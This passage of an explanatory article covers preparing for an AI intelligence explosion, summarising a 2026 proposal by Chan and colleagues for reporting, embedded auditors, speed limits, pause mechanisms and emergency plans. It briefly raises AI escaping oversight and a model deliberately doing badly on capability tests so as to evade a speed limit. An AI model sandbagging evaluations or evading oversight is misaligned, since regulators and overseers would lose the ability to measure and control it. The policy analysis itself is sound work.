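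The calculation is only an illustration, as it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that researchers make each other more productive. In Jones's model, crowding keeps λ at or below 1. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, progress would not accelerate. The equation also reaches infinity about two months after the tenfold mark, so it can't describe the later stages accurately. But a forecaster who can't rule out a case like this can't count on having time to prepare after the acceleration becomes obvious.

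People would still think, talk and make decisions at their usual pace as technology accelerated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. This would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but legislatures and courts would still have fixed schedules.

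Defences may also fall behind for physical reasons. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defence has a better chance of keeping pace.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems can wait, and that well-behaved superintelligent systems could solve some of these later. Other problems have to be dealt with before such systems exist. For example, agreements to share power need to be made in advance, probably because parties find it easier to agree to share while none of them knows who will be ahead.

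### What Chan and colleagues propose

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the fullest recent plan for preparing in advance. The group includes Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, so their companies have not necessarily endorsed the proposals.

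Chan and colleagues conclude only that a route to an intelligence explosion exists that is consistent with the evidence. They want governments to prepare anyway because the consequences could be extreme and preparation takes time. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they find the evidence on the other obstacles mixed, indirect or missing. For example, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, although in coding and mathematics models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results.

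An intelligence explosion could concentrate power, as well as outpace society and escape oversight. A country might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this could be tempted to strike first. A company or faction with secret access to the best systems might use them to manipulate decision-makers in its own country.

The first group of proposals would give governments better information. Companies would report standard indicators of automation, progress and research spending to governments and independent auditors. They would also have to explain how they oversee AI systems used in important research decisions and report incidents involving internal systems. Governments could go further and require outside evaluation before a company uses a new model internally, or place auditors inside the company. American regulators already supervise nuclear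 power stations and banks in similar ways. The strictest requirements would apply only to companies with the most capable research systems.

Embedded auditors would be particularly useful if AI development accelerated quickly, because they wouldn't have to wait for a quarterly report. They could also see AI systems that a company uses but never releases.

A second group of measures would slow or stop the process if necessary. Companies might have to show that they can monitor their automated research before continuing it. Governments could limit how fast capabilities increase, which Chan and colleagues call a speed limit. Data centres would prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, and some AI researchers would have to work on networks with no outside connection. Countries would share information about incidents, develop ways to check that others keep to an agreement, and rehearse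 crises in war games.

A speed limit has to be set on some measure of progress, and none of the available measures is very good. A limit on training compute would not catch a software-driven explosion, in which better algorithms produce progress on the same chips. A limit on benchmark scores might fail if a model deliberately did badly on the tests. Auditors with access to a company's experiments could judge the pace better than outsiders can, so the second group of proposals depends heavily on the first.

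The remaining measures would help society cope if an intelligence explosion happened anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would also learn to use AI safely in their own work, pay for medical defences against engineered diseases and give citizens AI tools for detecting abuses of power. Much of this would be useful even without an explosion, and none of it requires predicting when one would happen.

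### Costs, competition and what is in place

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions have drawbacks. Slower progress would delay medical cures and other benefits, perhaps by years. A government could also abuse its powers, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one. Excessive concentration of power is already one of the dangers, and a badly designed safeguard could make it worse.

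Competition is probably the greatest practical obstacle. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and a country may fear losing a military advantage. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of verifying a joint slowdown before they need one. Verification would reduce the fear that others will cheat, but it wouldn't persuade a government to slow down if it expects to win the race.

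These objections apply much less to reporting than to a speed limit. If no explosion comes, a reporting rule will have meant some paperwork for companies and perhaps some loss of secrecy, while a speed limit could have needlessly delayed useful technology. This supports Chan and colleagues' recommendation that governments prepare the measures in advance and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. But a government that waits for very strong evidence before using its powers may run out of time, as in the 17-month example.

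When the paper appeared, existing rules fell well short of these proposals. Chan and colleagues cite laws in California and New York and a European code of practice. They find that current reporting frameworks either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Some companies publish such indicators voluntarily, but they choose what to include.

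Stan reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models by then. The pause shows that a leading company can stop work in response to a warning, even in a competitive industry. But it covered only OpenAI's models, and the company itself would decide when it was safe to resume.
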